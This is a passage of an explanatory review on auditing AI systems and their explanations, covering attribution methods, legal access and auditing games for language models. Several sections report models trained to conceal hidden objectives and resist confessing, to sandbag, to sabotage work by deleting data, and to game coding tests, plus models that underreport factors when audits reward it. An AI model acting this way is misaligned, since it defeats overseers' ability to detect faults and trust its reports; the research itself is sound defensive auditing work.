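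The cases came from five models, three from the Qwen family and two from DeepSeek. Each answered 200 questions from each of four benchmarks, which cover social bias, mathematics, reading across several documents, and yes-or-no questions that require reasoning from evidence. The researchers then let the models choose from a menu of possible reports. When the menu showed the expected reward for each report, the models overwhelmingly chose to report zero if the checks followed the report and to report truthfully if they didn't. When the models had only a description of the audit rule, they adapted much less. Over repeated rounds with feedback, their reports shifted in the predicted direction.

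So current models rarely work out this incentive without help. A company is more likely to work it out, because it can study how auditors choose their checks before deciding what to disclose.

An explanation can also leave out factors when nobody is trying to hide them. In one question, John did well in the mathematics part of a job interview and Helen did badly, and the model had to say who was good at mathematics. DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered John and rated the influence of the candidates' identity at zero, although changing it altered the answer. An auditor who relied on this rating would never have tested identity. The error may be less serious than it looks, because swapping the two people's identities could also swap who did well.

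The theorem behind the 10% rule compares honest reporting only with reporting zero for everything. The researchers tested partly distorted reports in simulations, and honest reporting did better there too. Replacing one factor at a time also misses effects that appear only when two factors change together.

The reserved checks can give some factors more weight than others. Zhang and colleagues suggest favouring factors that are critical to safety or that past reports have understated. For a lender, these might be ethnicity, sex and neighbourhood. Specialists in lending could draw up the list before they see the bank's explanation.

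### Explanations that auditors build themselves

An auditor who can't query the system may still have records of what it did. Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rule of Thumb*, propose a method of explanation that needs nothing else. It fits one formula to all the records, in which each input value receives a number and the sum of these numbers predicts the system's output. During fitting, the method hides inputs at random, so the formula has to predict as well as possible from any set J of known inputs:

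C(x) ≈ F( Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + G ), summed over the inputs j in J.

Here C(x) is the system's output for case x, and G is the starting value when one knows nothing about the case. If the output is a yes or a no, F turns the sum into a probability. The number fⱼ(xⱼ) is the importance of input j, which is how much one's prediction of the output should change on learning that input's value. SHAP and LIME instead need new queries for each explanation. When the system is a language model, the default is 500 queries for SHAP and 5,000 for LIME.

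Rawal and colleagues tried the method on Amazon's product ranking, which outsiders can't query. The Markup, a news organisation, had collected pairs of products that Amazon placed first and second in search results. Its journalists trained a stand-in model to predict which product came first, and explained the model with SHAP. Rawal and colleagues compared five stand-ins, including The Markup's, that were 69% to 72% accurate. All five relied most on whether the product was an Amazon brand, but they differed on what mattered next, so Amazon could have dismissed the other findings as quirks of the stand-in. Rule of Thumb likewise found that being an Amazon brand mattered most. It also gave high importance to whether Amazon itself was the seller, which the earlier analysis had missed. This may mean that Amazon favours its own sales over those of independent merchants.

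The finding is a lead but not yet proof, because an input can help predict the ranking without the ranking using it, and the method measures only prediction. If Amazon sells most of its own brands itself, knowing the seller helps predict the ranking even when only the brand affects it. An auditor could test whether the seller matters by excluding Amazon's brands and comparing similar products sold by Amazon and by independent merchants.

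For the same reason, Rule of Thumb would give some importance to an unused ethnicity code in the loan model, as SHAP did when ethnicity was associated with neighbourhood. This importance would still be a good reason to look for a proxy. The method has an advantage here because the auditor can add attributes that the system never received as inputs. Rawal and colleagues added race, gender and political orientation in a test of résumé screening and found that these attributes had negligible importance.

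Rule of Thumb is also a fitted model, but the auditor, not the company, chooses the form of its formula. The method also held up well against deception. In each of ten tests with models designed to mislead SHAP or LIME, it ranked the sensitive attribute first in more than 89% of cases. SHAP and LIME did so in more than 5% of cases only once. Those models based their decisions on simple rules about the sensitive attribute, so a model that combines it with many other inputs would be a harder test.

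### The access and legal powers each remedy needs

A company that won't show its model could still prove that it computed its explanations as agreed. In *ExpProof*, Yadav and colleagues have the company publish a cryptographic commitment, which ties it to one set of weights without revealing them. The company sends a zero-knowledge proof with each explanation, so the recipient can verify that the company ran LIME correctly on that model. The recipient contributes to the random seed, which prevents the company from trying many seeds and keeping the most flattering result. Producing a proof for standard LIME took at most about 1.5 minutes and checking it took about 0.12 seconds, though the neural networks tested had only two layers of 16 units.

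The proof doesn't show that LIME's explanation is faithful or that the company built the model honestly. The company may have trained several models and kept the most convenient one. According to *Adversarial Multiplicity* (2026), even refitting the model from the same code and data wouldn't reveal that choice.

| Remedy | Access the auditor needs | Legal power or duty | What can still go wrong |
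|---|---|---|---|
| Compare explanations with pooled decisions | Many people's decisions and explanations | People's right to an explanation of their own decision | Too few people fall within each region |
| Rerun the explanation procedure | Model, code, data, seeds and ranking | Company's duty to fix and disclose the procedure in advance | The company conceals what it discarded |
| Reserve checks that ignore the report | Queries with inputs the auditor chooses | Power to demand queries | Effects of combined inputs go unnoticed |
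| Build the explanation from records | Past inputs and outputs | Access to data, unless the outputs are public | The auditor mistakes a correlated input for one the system uses |
| Verify cryptographic proofs | The proofs alone | Company's duty to commit to one model and method | The method or the model is itself misleading |

For a criterion such as "ethnicity does not change the decision", reserved checks are the most direct remedy, but the auditor may have no right to make them. As Rawal and colleagues read the EU AI Act, the authorities that supervise high-risk systems can obtain the training, validation and test data, but normally can't run new cases through the system. They can obtain source code only in limited circumstances, for example after other testing has proved insufficient. The EU's AI Office can get direct access to general-purpose models under specific conditions. Researchers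 and civil society groups have fewer rights, and Rawal and colleagues call the data access that the Digital Services Act gives outsiders a rare exception.

Rule of Thumb suits these limited powers best, but it needs the system's output for every case as well as the data. A lender's test data may show who applied and who repaid, but not whom the current model would refuse. If the lender has to supply those decisions, the authority is again trusting the company, and should compare a sample of them with the letters applicants received.

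## Language models: finding hidden behaviour and getting the same explanation twice

A lending auditor can start with a short list of factors to check, such as ethnicity, sex and neighbourhood. The auditor of a language model often has no such list, because the model can respond to almost any text in almost any way. It might favour one country's interests in policy discussions and behave normally in every other conversation. The auditor can ask the model for its reasons, but the answer may be incomplete or false, and some audit rules reward a model for leaving things out.

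Researchers therefore hope that explanations of a model's internals will reveal hidden behaviour that talking to the model doesn't. An auditor can rely on such explanations only if they help find real faults and a second auditor would get the same explanations.

### The auditing game

In an auditing game, one team trains a model to have a hidden behaviour, and investigators who don't know what it is try to find it. The first team knows the answer, so it can check whether the investigators are right, which is rarely possible with a deployed model. Researchers judge a tool by comparing how often investigators succeed with and without it.

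*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks and colleagues, 2025) proposed this method. It used a model that secretly aimed for high ratings from the automated scorers used in training. Three of the four human teams found this aim, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). In a later game, reported in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), human investigators classified only one of five models correctly at first and two of five later, and they wrongly flagged harmless models.

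A handful of teams can't show which tools help. People also can't play the same game twice, because they know the answer after the first round. Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* replaces the human teams with AI agents, which can start afresh for each attempt. A single agent solved the Marks game 13% of the time, and often failed because it fixed on an early idea. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. Tools for reading the model's internals and for searching its training data were key to winning. The researchers had used this game to develop the agents, so the agents may do worse on other games.

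### What helped the investigators in AuditBench

Testing one model with one hidden aim is a narrow test. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models with 14 different hidden behaviours, including flattery, invented citations about AI safety and a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. They started from Llama 3.3 70B, whose weights are public. For each behaviour, they trained some models on conversations that demonstrated it and others on 40,000 invented documents describing a model that had it.

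According to Sheshadri and colleagues' summary of the work, when the models were asked about their behaviour, those that had learned it from documents confessed on about 51% of test prompts, and those that had learned it from conversations confessed on about 9%. The researchers therefore trained the models not to confess, using either a weaker method that only showed them good evasions or a stronger one that also penalised confessions. The stronger method reduced the rates to about 2% and 1%, respectively. The researchers implanted each of the 14 behaviours in two ways and concealed it in two ways, which produced 56 models.

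The investigator was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always chat with the audited model, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. At the end it submitted up to ten guesses, and another language model judged whether any described the hidden behaviour. The researchers ran the agent 16 times for each combination of audited model and tool.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Access | Runs that found the behaviour |
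|---|---|---|
| None | Black-box | 35.5% |
| Raw text for the model to continue, written by a helper model | Black-box | 58.0% |
| Messages the model writes in the user's place, prompted by a helper model | Black-box | 53.2% |
| Opening words forced on the model's answers, chosen by a helper model | Black-box | 51.6% |
| Results from Petri, an automated tester | Black-box | 30.9% |
| Changing the model's internal states to make it more honest | White-box | 22.3% |

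The three best tools all used a helper model to write varied inputs. Without the helper, the same techniques did no better than chat, at 34.5% to 35.0%. The agent never used plain text continuation in two thirds of the runs that offered it. Much of the gain therefore came from trying many different inputs, which the agent didn't do on its own.

White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and received the weaker training in concealment. They lowered it by 3 to 4 percentage points on models with the stronger training.

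One of the successes involved models that expressed scepticism whenever someone discussed specific AI legislation. The agent found this bias in one of 16 runs with chat alone, and in eight with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal states down into features that people can label. The features concerned AI governance and criticism of government, so the agent asked about AI policy and noticed the bias. With an activation oracle, a second language model that answers questions about the first one's internal states, the agent succeeded in 14 runs. But it succeeded in 15 with two of the black-box tools.

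The agent didn't always use the relevant evidence a tool produced, a problem Sheshadri and colleagues call a tool-to-agent gap. For example, another model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed only the given tests. The sparse autoencoder produced features about the input format of programming contests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and coding. The tool for honesty instead led models to admit to misconduct they hadn't been trained in, and the agent wasted time on these false leads.

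The best AuditBench tools produce more and better tests rather than explanations, like the suggested messages that helped students attack a shopping assistant. An outside auditor needs more than an ordinary chat window to use them, because the provider must let the auditor set the opening words of an answer or submit raw text. Many commercial services don't allow either.

The success rates also overstate how useful the tools would be in a real audit, where making ten accusations and getting one right would not be enough. Every model in AuditBench has a hidden behaviour, so the benchmark can't measure how often a tool leads an agent to accuse a harmless model. On the hardest models, which were trained on conversations and given the stronger concealment training, no tool beat chat by more than 2.1 points.

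### Models that give no reason or a false one

A white-box tool can look more useful than it is if the model's outputs alone would have revealed the behaviour. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) control for this in *Pando* by deciding in advance what each model's outputs will reveal about it.

The experiment used 720 small models, all based on Gemma 2 2B and trained to make yes-or-no decisions such as whether to buy a car. Each model follows a hidden decision tree that uses between one and four of ten named inputs. A third of the models learned to give their true reasons, a third to give false reasons naming only inputs the tree doesn't use, and a third to give no reasons.

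The investigator saw ten random cases with the model's decisions and, in most conditions, one tool's output for those cases. One language model then wrote down what it thought the rule was, and a second applied this rule to the other 90 cases. The table shows how many of those 90 decisions the second model predicted correctly.

| What the investigator saw besides ten decisions | No reasons | True reasons | False reasons |
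|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's stated reasons | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Simple gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

When the model gave its true reasons, reading them was the best method and required no white-box tool. When it gave false reasons or none, only the two gradient-based methods helped. Both estimate how much each input affects the decision. The logit lens instead translates the model's intermediate states into the words it would produce if it stopped there, and circuit tracing follows influence through the network.

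To examine why most tools failed, Zhong and colleagues calculated how much of the variation in each tool's input scores depended on which input was being scored, and how much on whether the decision tree used that input. Use in the tree explained about 56% of the variation for relevance patching but about 2% for the logit lens, where the identity of the input explained 47%. The logit lens therefore mostly reflected what was in the model's input. An auditor who wants to know whether a lender's model uses ethnicity would learn little from finding that ethnicity appears in the input.

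Relevance patching gives a real but small gain. A simple program with no access to the models' internals, built on the knowledge that the rule was a decision tree, considered only the trees consistent with the ten answers. It predicted 77.1% of decisions when models gave no reasons and 78.5% when they gave false ones. Knowing the form of the rule therefore helped almost as much as the best white-box tool, just as knowing that a lender's model is linear made the auditor's work much easier in XAudit.

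Pando's investigators also had to work with random cases, whereas an auditor who can choose cases could change one input at a time. The white-box tools had their largest advantage when there were few cases. With only three, relevance patching led by about 10 points. White-box tools may be most useful to an auditor who has very few queries.

### Predicting what an edit will do

Nobody planted the most important faults in deployed models, so there are no known answers to check explanations against. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) instead tests whether an explanation helps someone predict how the model's behaviour changes when the prompt changes.

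In one example, Gemma 3 27B had to explain a script containing a function called randomNum, which takes two numbers named max and min. For the inputs 10 and 2, the function returns a whole number from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the range incorrectly in 26 of 30 attempts, typically as 2 to 9. When the investigators renamed the two numbers a and b, it made the mistake only once in 30 attempts, which supports the explanation that the original names caused the mistake.

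Karvonen and colleagues automated this process with an AI agent that looks for unexpected behaviour in a model's answers to real users' prompts, then runs 5 to 15 experiments, each with an edited prompt. They turned the results into claims that a certain edit would change how often the behaviour occurs. They counted a claim as true if the edit had changed the rate by at least 50 percentage points and false if the change was at most 15 points. The false claims were hard to dismiss because the agent had selected them as promising enough to test.

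Another AI agent then judged each claim using the original conversation. In some conditions it could also use an activation oracle, a sparse autoencoder or a natural-language autoencoder, which describes internal states in ordinary sentences. None of the three tools improved its predictions for either of the two models the researchers studied. The result held with predictors from three companies, and after another AI system had optimised the prompts and settings for each tool overnight.

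The tools sometimes improved the predictions, but misleading outputs cancelled out the gains. The outputs usually mentioned both the feature the edit would change and the behaviour, but rarely connected them. Only 0.6% of the natural-language autoencoder's true claims explicitly stated that the feature caused the behaviour. The predictor had to guess the connection, which it could already do from the conversation.

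Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that an auditor who can edit the prompt doesn't need to predict the result. They consider their test a proxy for harder cases in which no clean edit exists, such as determining whether a model behaved well because it recognised that it was being tested. Failure on the easier cases suggests failure on the harder ones but doesn't prove it. The predictor could only read the model's internal states, so the result doesn't cover methods that change them. It also doesn't cover Pando's gradient methods, which Karvonen and colleagues did not test.

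In the same experiments, the researchers trained models to predict how edits would change their own answers, and the models improved substantially. But a different model trained on the same data predicted the first model's behaviour equally well. The researchers found no evidence that a model has special access to its own workings, so an auditor has no reason to trust a model's account of itself over an outsider's account based on the same evidence.

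### From implanted faults to natural ones

White-box tools helped in several games with implanted behaviours but failed on natural ones. Karvonen and colleagues suggest this is because training a model on one narrow behaviour can leave traces that appear even in unrelated conversations. If a model has learned to keep a certain word secret, for example, an investigator can look for a concept that is active inside the model but absent from the conversation. The names max and min, however, were in the prompt. The investigator had to find out that they mattered, and a list of active concepts doesn't show that.

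Even among implanted behaviours, the results depend on how researchers implant them. A model organism is a model that researchers train to have a fault so that they can study it. In *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026), Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues gave small models three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in discussions of the military. They used seven training methods and adjusted each one so that models with the same quirk displayed it about equally often.

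Some methods still produced models that were much harder to audit than others. Models trained with the most realistic method, which mixed the quirk into the original training instead of adding it afterwards, were usually among the hardest. The researchers also taught fresh models a quirk by training them to imitate the answers of models that already had it. Investigators with an activation oracle identified the quirk 16.3% of the time in these imitators, compared with 41.1% in the models trained directly.

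This suggests that auditing games make white-box tools look better than they are. But Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) found in *How to Train Your Model Organism* that the games can also make these tools look worse, because implanting a behaviour can damage a model's other abilities, and the damage can make the behaviour harder to read. They retrained 80 of the Pando models with a gentler method. The originals had scored only 86% as well as the unmodified model in general conversation, and another model could easily tell their written reasoning from the unmodified model's. Where retraining restored more of a model's general ability, the logit lens also tended to work better. They found a similar association in 19 of the models with harmless quirks.

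The logit lens may therefore have done badly in Pando partly because the models were damaged. But these are correlations, and they don't show that the logit lens would work on an undamaged commercial model. An auditor can't treat a success rate from any of these benchmarks as the chance of finding a fault in a deployed system, or be sure whether it overestimates or underestimates that chance.

Wang and colleagues also built models with faults that matter in a particular field. One model favours a diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis for women, another favours aggressive treatment for young patients, and a third favours low doses for Asian patients. For each bias, the researchers wrote pairs of matching cases, one with the patient characteristic that triggers it and one without. A medical auditor could use the same pairs to test a real system, but would have no such use for test cases about a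 model's quirk involving submarines.

### From AI investigators to human auditors

Most of these studies used AI agents as investigators, and a tool that confuses an agent might still help a person. A programmer who saw features about contest input formats might have immediately suspected cheating on tests. Anthropic warns that its agents sometimes struggle in ways people wouldn't, such as losing track during a long investigation, and that this limits what anyone can conclude about which tools would help human auditors.

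A game at the same company shows what a person can add to an automated audit. For *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data, and included two harmless models for comparison. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 test conversations per audit, along with scores and a summary. A researcher who does such audits as part of the company's normal process then classified all five models correctly within a two-hour limit.

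Without the researcher, the automated auditor would have exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had correctly flagged incriminating conversations with the other two, but this evidence did not show up in the averages or the summary. The researcher found it by reading the conversations with the most worrying scores. Only one expert took part, and the models did not try to hide, so the result may not hold for other auditors or more careful saboteurs. Still, it shows that an auditor who reads only the summary of an AI investigation can miss evidence that the investigation found.

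### Two analysts and one circuit

If a white-box explanation reveals something about a model, a second auditor should be able to reach the same conclusion about that model. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) tests this for circuits, a popular kind of explanation in research on models' internals.

A language model consists of components arranged in layers, and each component passes its results to later ones. A circuit is a subset of the connections between components that supposedly produces a certain behaviour. To find one, an analyst runs the model on a normal prompt and on an altered version, swaps internal values between the two runs, measures how much each connection affects the answer, and keeps those with the largest effect.

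Mahale used GPT-2 small, an old model with 32,491 such connections, and a standard task in which the model should continue a sentence such as "Anna and Tom were in the park, and Tom gave the ball to" with "Anna". Analysts looking for the circuit behind this ability must make several choices, and Mahale took every option from published software.

| Choice | Options | Disagreement if everyone makes the same choice |
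|---|---|---|
| How to measure the circuit's performance | 4 | 59.4% |
| How to disable a connection | 7 | 70.1% |
| What the search for connections optimises | 7 | 70.2% |
| Where to set the cutoff for the circuit's size | 3 | 70.7% |
| How to alter the prompts | 4 | 70.9% |
| Which wording of the task to use | 2 | 72.3% |
| Which random sample of prompts to use | 5 | 73.1% |

One of the seven search options crashed every time. The rest allowed 15,840 valid combinations, of which 7,561 produced a circuit. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a statement about whether the behaviour depended mainly on early, middle or late layers, and whether the circuit involved few or many components. A provider might put this kind of statement in its technical documentation under the EU AI Act.

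The most common statement, which came from 41.1% of the analyses, was that the behaviour depends on many components, mainly in early layers. The second most common, from 28.5%, was that it depends on few components, mainly in late layers. These statements contradict each other, although they describe the same model doing the same task.

To measure disagreement, Mahale calculates the chance that two randomly chosen analyses lead to different statements. If N is the number of analyses and n_c is the number that lead to statement c, this chance is

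F = 1 − Σ n_c(n_c − 1) / [N(N − 1)],

where the sum runs over all the statements. With thousands of analyses, each term is almost exactly the square of a statement's share. The two most common statements contribute 0.411² + 0.285², or about 0.25, and the other seven together add about 0.02. F is therefore about 0.73: two analysts who made reasonable choices at random would disagree 73.2% of the time. The last column of the table gives the same figure after everyone has agreed on one choice. Agreeing on the performance measure helps most, but analysts would still disagree more often than not.

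The circuits Mahale compared don't behave like interchangeable versions of one mechanism. The median pair had only 4% of their combined connections in common. The circuits also got different examples right, with agreement barely above what chance would produce given how often each was correct.

Some of the disagreement comes from the circuits' sizes, which varied from 10 connections to 10,000. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size and ignored the part of the statement about size, the disagreement fell to 27.1%. The rate was 38.2% for random circuits of the same sizes, so the analyses contain some real information. But a finding that has about a one in four chance of changing with the analyst would still be a problem for an auditor.

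### A rule for standards bodies

Mahale proposes a rule that a standards body could apply without deciding which analysis is correct. The provider lists all the choices a competent analyst could defend, with a published source for each, runs all the combinations, and reports the share that led to the most common statement. The statement is acceptable if

π* ≥ 1 − α,

where π* is that share and α is the disagreement the standards body will tolerate. If it tolerates 20%, at least 80% of the analyses must agree. In the experiment π* was 0.411, so the statement fails. A much vaguer version, intended for a person affected by a decision and with only two possible answers, reached 0.729 and also failed.

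The rule is useful because it forces the provider to reveal how much the conclusion depends on the provider's own choices. A company that tried twenty settings and filed the most flattering result would have to report the other nineteen. But the rule counts every combination equally, so the provider can influence the result by choosing which settings to list. If it lists ten nearly identical settings that support one statement and two that support another, the first will easily get the higher count. Citing a published source for each setting doesn't prevent this. A regulator would do better to set one list for all providers, as Hinns and colleagues recommend for counterfactuals.

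Explanations can also agree without being faithful to the model, because analysts who use the same flawed method might all reach the same false conclusion. Even a perfectly stable statement about early layers would be of little use to an auditor, because no audit criterion depends on which layers a model uses. The rule can exclude bad explanations, but the auditor still has to check that the rest are true and relevant.

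The study covers one small model and one task, and Mahale makes no claim about larger models. A replication on a second model, Pythia-160m, is planned. Until there are results for larger models, the 73.2% figure supports requiring a stability test from anyone who submits a circuit as evidence, but it should not be used to estimate how often such evidence is wrong.

### Disagreement over simpler explanations

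Researchers have long known that feature attribution methods, which are older than circuits, can give contradictory explanations, and they call this the disagreement problem. LIME and SHAP gave contradictory explanations for the refused loan applicant, although the calculations were correct.

Suppose a lender approves anyone with a high income or large savings, and an applicant has both. Leave-one-out, a simple attribution method, removes one input at a time and records how the output changes. Without the high income, the applicant still gets the loan because of the savings, so income gets a score of 0. Savings get 0 for the same reason. SHAP can compare the applicant with someone who has neither, averaging each input's effect over the two orders in which the lender could learn the facts. Whichever fact comes first turns a refusal into an approval, and the second changes nothing, so each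 input gets one half. An auditor could conclude from leave-one-out that neither input matters, and from SHAP that both matter equally. Neither set of scores shows that either input alone is enough for approval.

Explanations from a single method can also change when the input changes slightly. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems* by applying leave-one-out to language models that classify texts. They took 200 texts from each of three collections and altered each text in 18 ways, for example by swapping letters, deleting words or translating it into German and back. With six models, this gave 64,800 cases. In each case, they checked whether the same word still had the most influence on the classification.

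| Model | Parameters | Cases in which the top word changed |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 110 million | 47.5% |
| RoBERTa | 125 million | 46.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 7 billion | 14.7% |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 15.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 14 billion | 11.9% |
| Llama 3.1 | 70 billion | 8.3% |

The older models, BERT and RoBERTa, have a different architecture and are far smaller, so we can't tell from the comparison which difference matters. The rates hardly changed when Zhang and colleagues looked only at cases where the classification stayed the same. An auditor of an older text classifier could therefore find that a few typing errors change the supposed reason for a decision without changing the decision.

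Some changes of this kind are appropriate, because a faithful explanation has to name another word if an alteration deletes the most influential one. Deleting words changed the top word in 83% of cases for the older models, while replacing words with synonyms and translating the text back and forth did so in only about 3%. Low rates can also be misleading. If a model is so confident that removing any one word makes no difference, all the words tie, and the researchers break the tie by picking the leftmost. The explanation would then look stable only because it contained no information. An auditor should check how much influence the top word has before treating its stability as a good sign.

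### Reviewing explanations together

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two peer-reviewed papers that reached contradictory conclusions about the same mechanism in a neural network. An auditor who had read only one of them would have had no reason to doubt it. A third paper later showed that both were partly right, but that their methods had made the results impossible to compare.

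Lan and colleagues propose a public platform where researchers can add replications, failed attempts and criticisms to a finding at any time. The community would turn the lessons into guidelines, and a tracking system would record which experiments and assumptions each claim depends on. Auditors can already follow some of the proposed guidelines. For example, they can run an explanation method on a model with random weights and distrust the method if the result looks just as convincing as it does for the trained model.

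The proposal would help auditors choose methods more than it would help them check a particular filing. A bank won't post its model on a public forum, and an audit may have to end long before the community has reviewed the evidence. Lan and colleagues warn against treating the guidelines as a definitive checklist, because a study can meet every item and still be wrong. Nobody has shown that such a platform would make auditors' conclusions more consistent.

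### Unstable explanations as leads

Defenders of these methods can accept this and reply that an explanation doesn't have to be stable to be useful. If two analysts get different explanations, they have two ideas to test, and the tests will show which is right. The agent in AuditBench used the sparse autoencoder this way. The features about AI regulation didn't prove the bias by themselves, but they led the agent to ask the questions that exposed it.

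This is a good reply for finding faults, but not for showing that none remain. The leads must also be better than those an auditor could get without the tool. Karvonen and colleagues looked at four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had suggested why a model behaved oddly. In one, a model answered an English prompt in Russian, apparently because its training data contained prompts that someone had translated into English without translating the answers. In all four cases, a language model could guess the cause from a description of the behaviour alone.

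Four cases are too few to dismiss the tools, and a cause is easier to recognise once someone has found it, but the cases do suggest a fair comparison. Researchers could give one group of auditors ten leads from a white-box tool and another group ten guesses from a language model that has seen only the conversation, then count how many of each prove correct when tested. If the guesses do as well, auditors would not need to negotiate access to the model's internals.

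The tests are often cheap. A full investigation by Karvonen and colleagues' agent, including all its edited prompts, cost one or two dollars. Some leads are harder to confirm, such as the one about translated prompts, which requires access to the training data. But when an auditor can test a lead by editing the prompt, the result is much easier to reproduce than a circuit. If a second auditor repeated the randomNum experiment, and the true error rates were close to those in the first experiment, this auditor would usually get between 22 and 30 errors in 30 attempts with the original names, and no more than three with the new ones. Both auditors would conclude that the names matter, whatever explanation led them to change the names.

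## The research agenda for explanations built for audits in particular fields

Even a rough explanation can suggest a useful test, as long as the test concerns the rule the auditor has to apply. Some researchers want explanations designed for particular fields because they expect generic ones to leave out what matters there. Applied to audits, their reasons add up to this argument:

1. Audit criteria differ from field to field.
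2. An explanation helps an auditor only if it bears on the audit criterion.
3. Generic methods report on a model's inputs, not on criteria.
4. Therefore, audits need explanations designed for each field.

### The premises and the objections to them

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0* (Longo, Brcic and colleagues, 2023) supports the first premise by comparing self-driving cars with systems that help doctors make decisions. A self-driving car must above all follow regulations, and details about its passengers matter less. Details about the patient are crucial to a clinical decision, which no regulation directly prescribes.

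The EU AI Act makes the same general demands of a high-risk system whether it scores loan applicants or marks exams, but one set of audit tools is not enough for every field. Nobody can fail a system for insufficient accuracy until someone decides which errors count, and a missed melanoma is a different kind of error from a wrongly refused loan. Herrera-Poyatos, Del Ser and colleagues (2025), in *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Systems*, therefore want audits to check a system against the rules of its sector and the specifications of its application, as well as against AI-wide rules. Some criteria, however, transfer almost unchanged. An auditor can use the same method to check whether ethnicity changes a loan decision or a hiring decision, and only the list of likely proxies differs.

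The second premise is false if "helps" includes discovering something new. The dermatologists who audited skin-cancer classifiers noticed the pink tint before anyone had written a criterion about colour. The premise is true if "helps" means providing evidence for a verdict, because an auditor can't fail a system for breaking a rule that doesn't exist. Anyone designing explanations for a field therefore has to choose between supporting verdicts and supporting discovery. An explanation that covers only existing criteria may be ideal for reaching a verdict but useless for showing a regulator that a new criterion is needed.

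The third premise is the easiest to refute as it stands. Yadav and colleagues proved that a generic counterfactual can show whether a linear model uses a certain input, and sometimes that is the audit criterion. The premise holds when the criterion concerns something that isn't an input. In an example from Longo and colleagues, a heatmap highlights the teeth of a 20-year-old whom a classifier has labelled a young adult. The heatmap doesn't show whether the classifier responded to white teeth or to a smile. If a rule banned employers from judging applicants by their facial expressions, an auditor would need to know which of the two it was.

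Even if all three premises were corrected, the conclusion wouldn't follow, because there may be easier ways to get what the auditor needs. For example, *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) proposes using generative AI to translate technical XAI output into explanations that make sense in the user's own field, while XAI is still used to validate the model. A language model could then reword the same SHAP chart for a banker or a doctor, and nobody would have to develop a new method for either.

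Having a language model reword the explanation would work if the auditor had the right information and only needed it in different words. But "neighbourhood contributed −3" contains no information about who lives in the neighbourhood, however it is worded. If the language model supplies that information from its training data, the auditor has one more claim to check.

The other alternative is to skip the explanations and write a list of tests for each field. Auditors can add a hospital's tag to X-rays or change the ethnicity code on a loan application, and others can easily repeat the test. This is a more serious objection. The best reply is that such a list covers only faults that someone already suspects, and that some suspicions are hard to test. In the dermatology audit, for instance, researchers had no reliable way to change most attributes of a lesion one at a time. Explanations designed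 for a field are worth building for these two cases, which is a smaller agenda than the argument seemed to support.

### How the proposals differ

Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues (2020), in *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability*, made an early case for starting with the context. They propose first asking who will read the explanation, what harm the system could do, which laws apply and whether the operator needs explanations for its own purposes. The next steps are to look at the available methods and choose a form of explanation whose benefits to society exceed its costs.

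In their manifesto, Longo and 18 colleagues list 27 open problems in XAI. One is adapting explanations to different domains, for which they propose "domain-specific explanation models" that include a field's knowledge, terminology and ways of reasoning. They treat the reader's goal as a separate problem and give the example of a regulator who wants to assess the fairness of loan offers and may need fairness metrics, information on compliance and possible sources of bias.

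An explanation for an audit has to solve both problems together. A dermatologist treating a patient and an auditor examining the same classifier use the same vocabulary, but the auditor needs to know how the classifier behaves across thousands of patients. The manifesto also sets no target for a domain-specific model, so it would be hard to tell whether one had succeeded.

Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues propose standardising the checks instead of building new models. They call for "a list of explainable assessments for each high-risk scenario" but give no examples. An assessment for lending might require the lender to show, for any refused applicant, whether the neighbourhood score changed the decision.

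Their eight scenarios come from the AI Act and are too broad for such lists. Their essential services scenario, for example, includes both credit scoring and robot-assisted surgery. A list that suited both would be too general to have the advantage of being made for one field.

Rong and Unhelkar (2025) write in *The Need for Human-AI Collaborative Methods for Conducting Audits* that audits of models in particular applications still rely largely on domain experts, who are in short supply and look for errors by hand. This limits how many audits are possible and how many problems they uncover. They propose research on methods that let people and AI conduct audits together.

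Such methods, like the AI aids in the shopping assistant study, could succeed without explaining the audited model. That would support Rong and Unhelkar's agenda, but not the case for domain-specific explanations.

*XAI Desiderata for Trustworthy AI* (Krutský, Němeček and colleagues, 2025) offers a compromise between generic methods and a separate method for every field. It sorts the AI Act's high-risk areas into four kinds of impact, such as access to rights or resources. The same six criteria guide the choice of an existing method in every area, but which ones matter most depends on the kind of impact and what the reader wants the explanation for.

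### Putting the goals in order

People often expect explanations to serve many goals at once, including fairness, trust and legal compliance. Zhang, Wang and Hermanns (2026), in *Bridging the Disciplinary Gap in Explainable AI*, argue that some of these goals depend on others, and that researchers should work out the order before designing a method. They draw the goals as a graph, where an arrow from one goal to another means nobody can meaningfully pursue the second until the first is in place.

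One of their two examples is a mandatory audit before a system goes on the market. The final goals are legal compliance and informed consent, which depend on properties of the system such as fairness, privacy and robustness. According to the graph, auditors need explanations they can access, understand and learn from to establish those properties.

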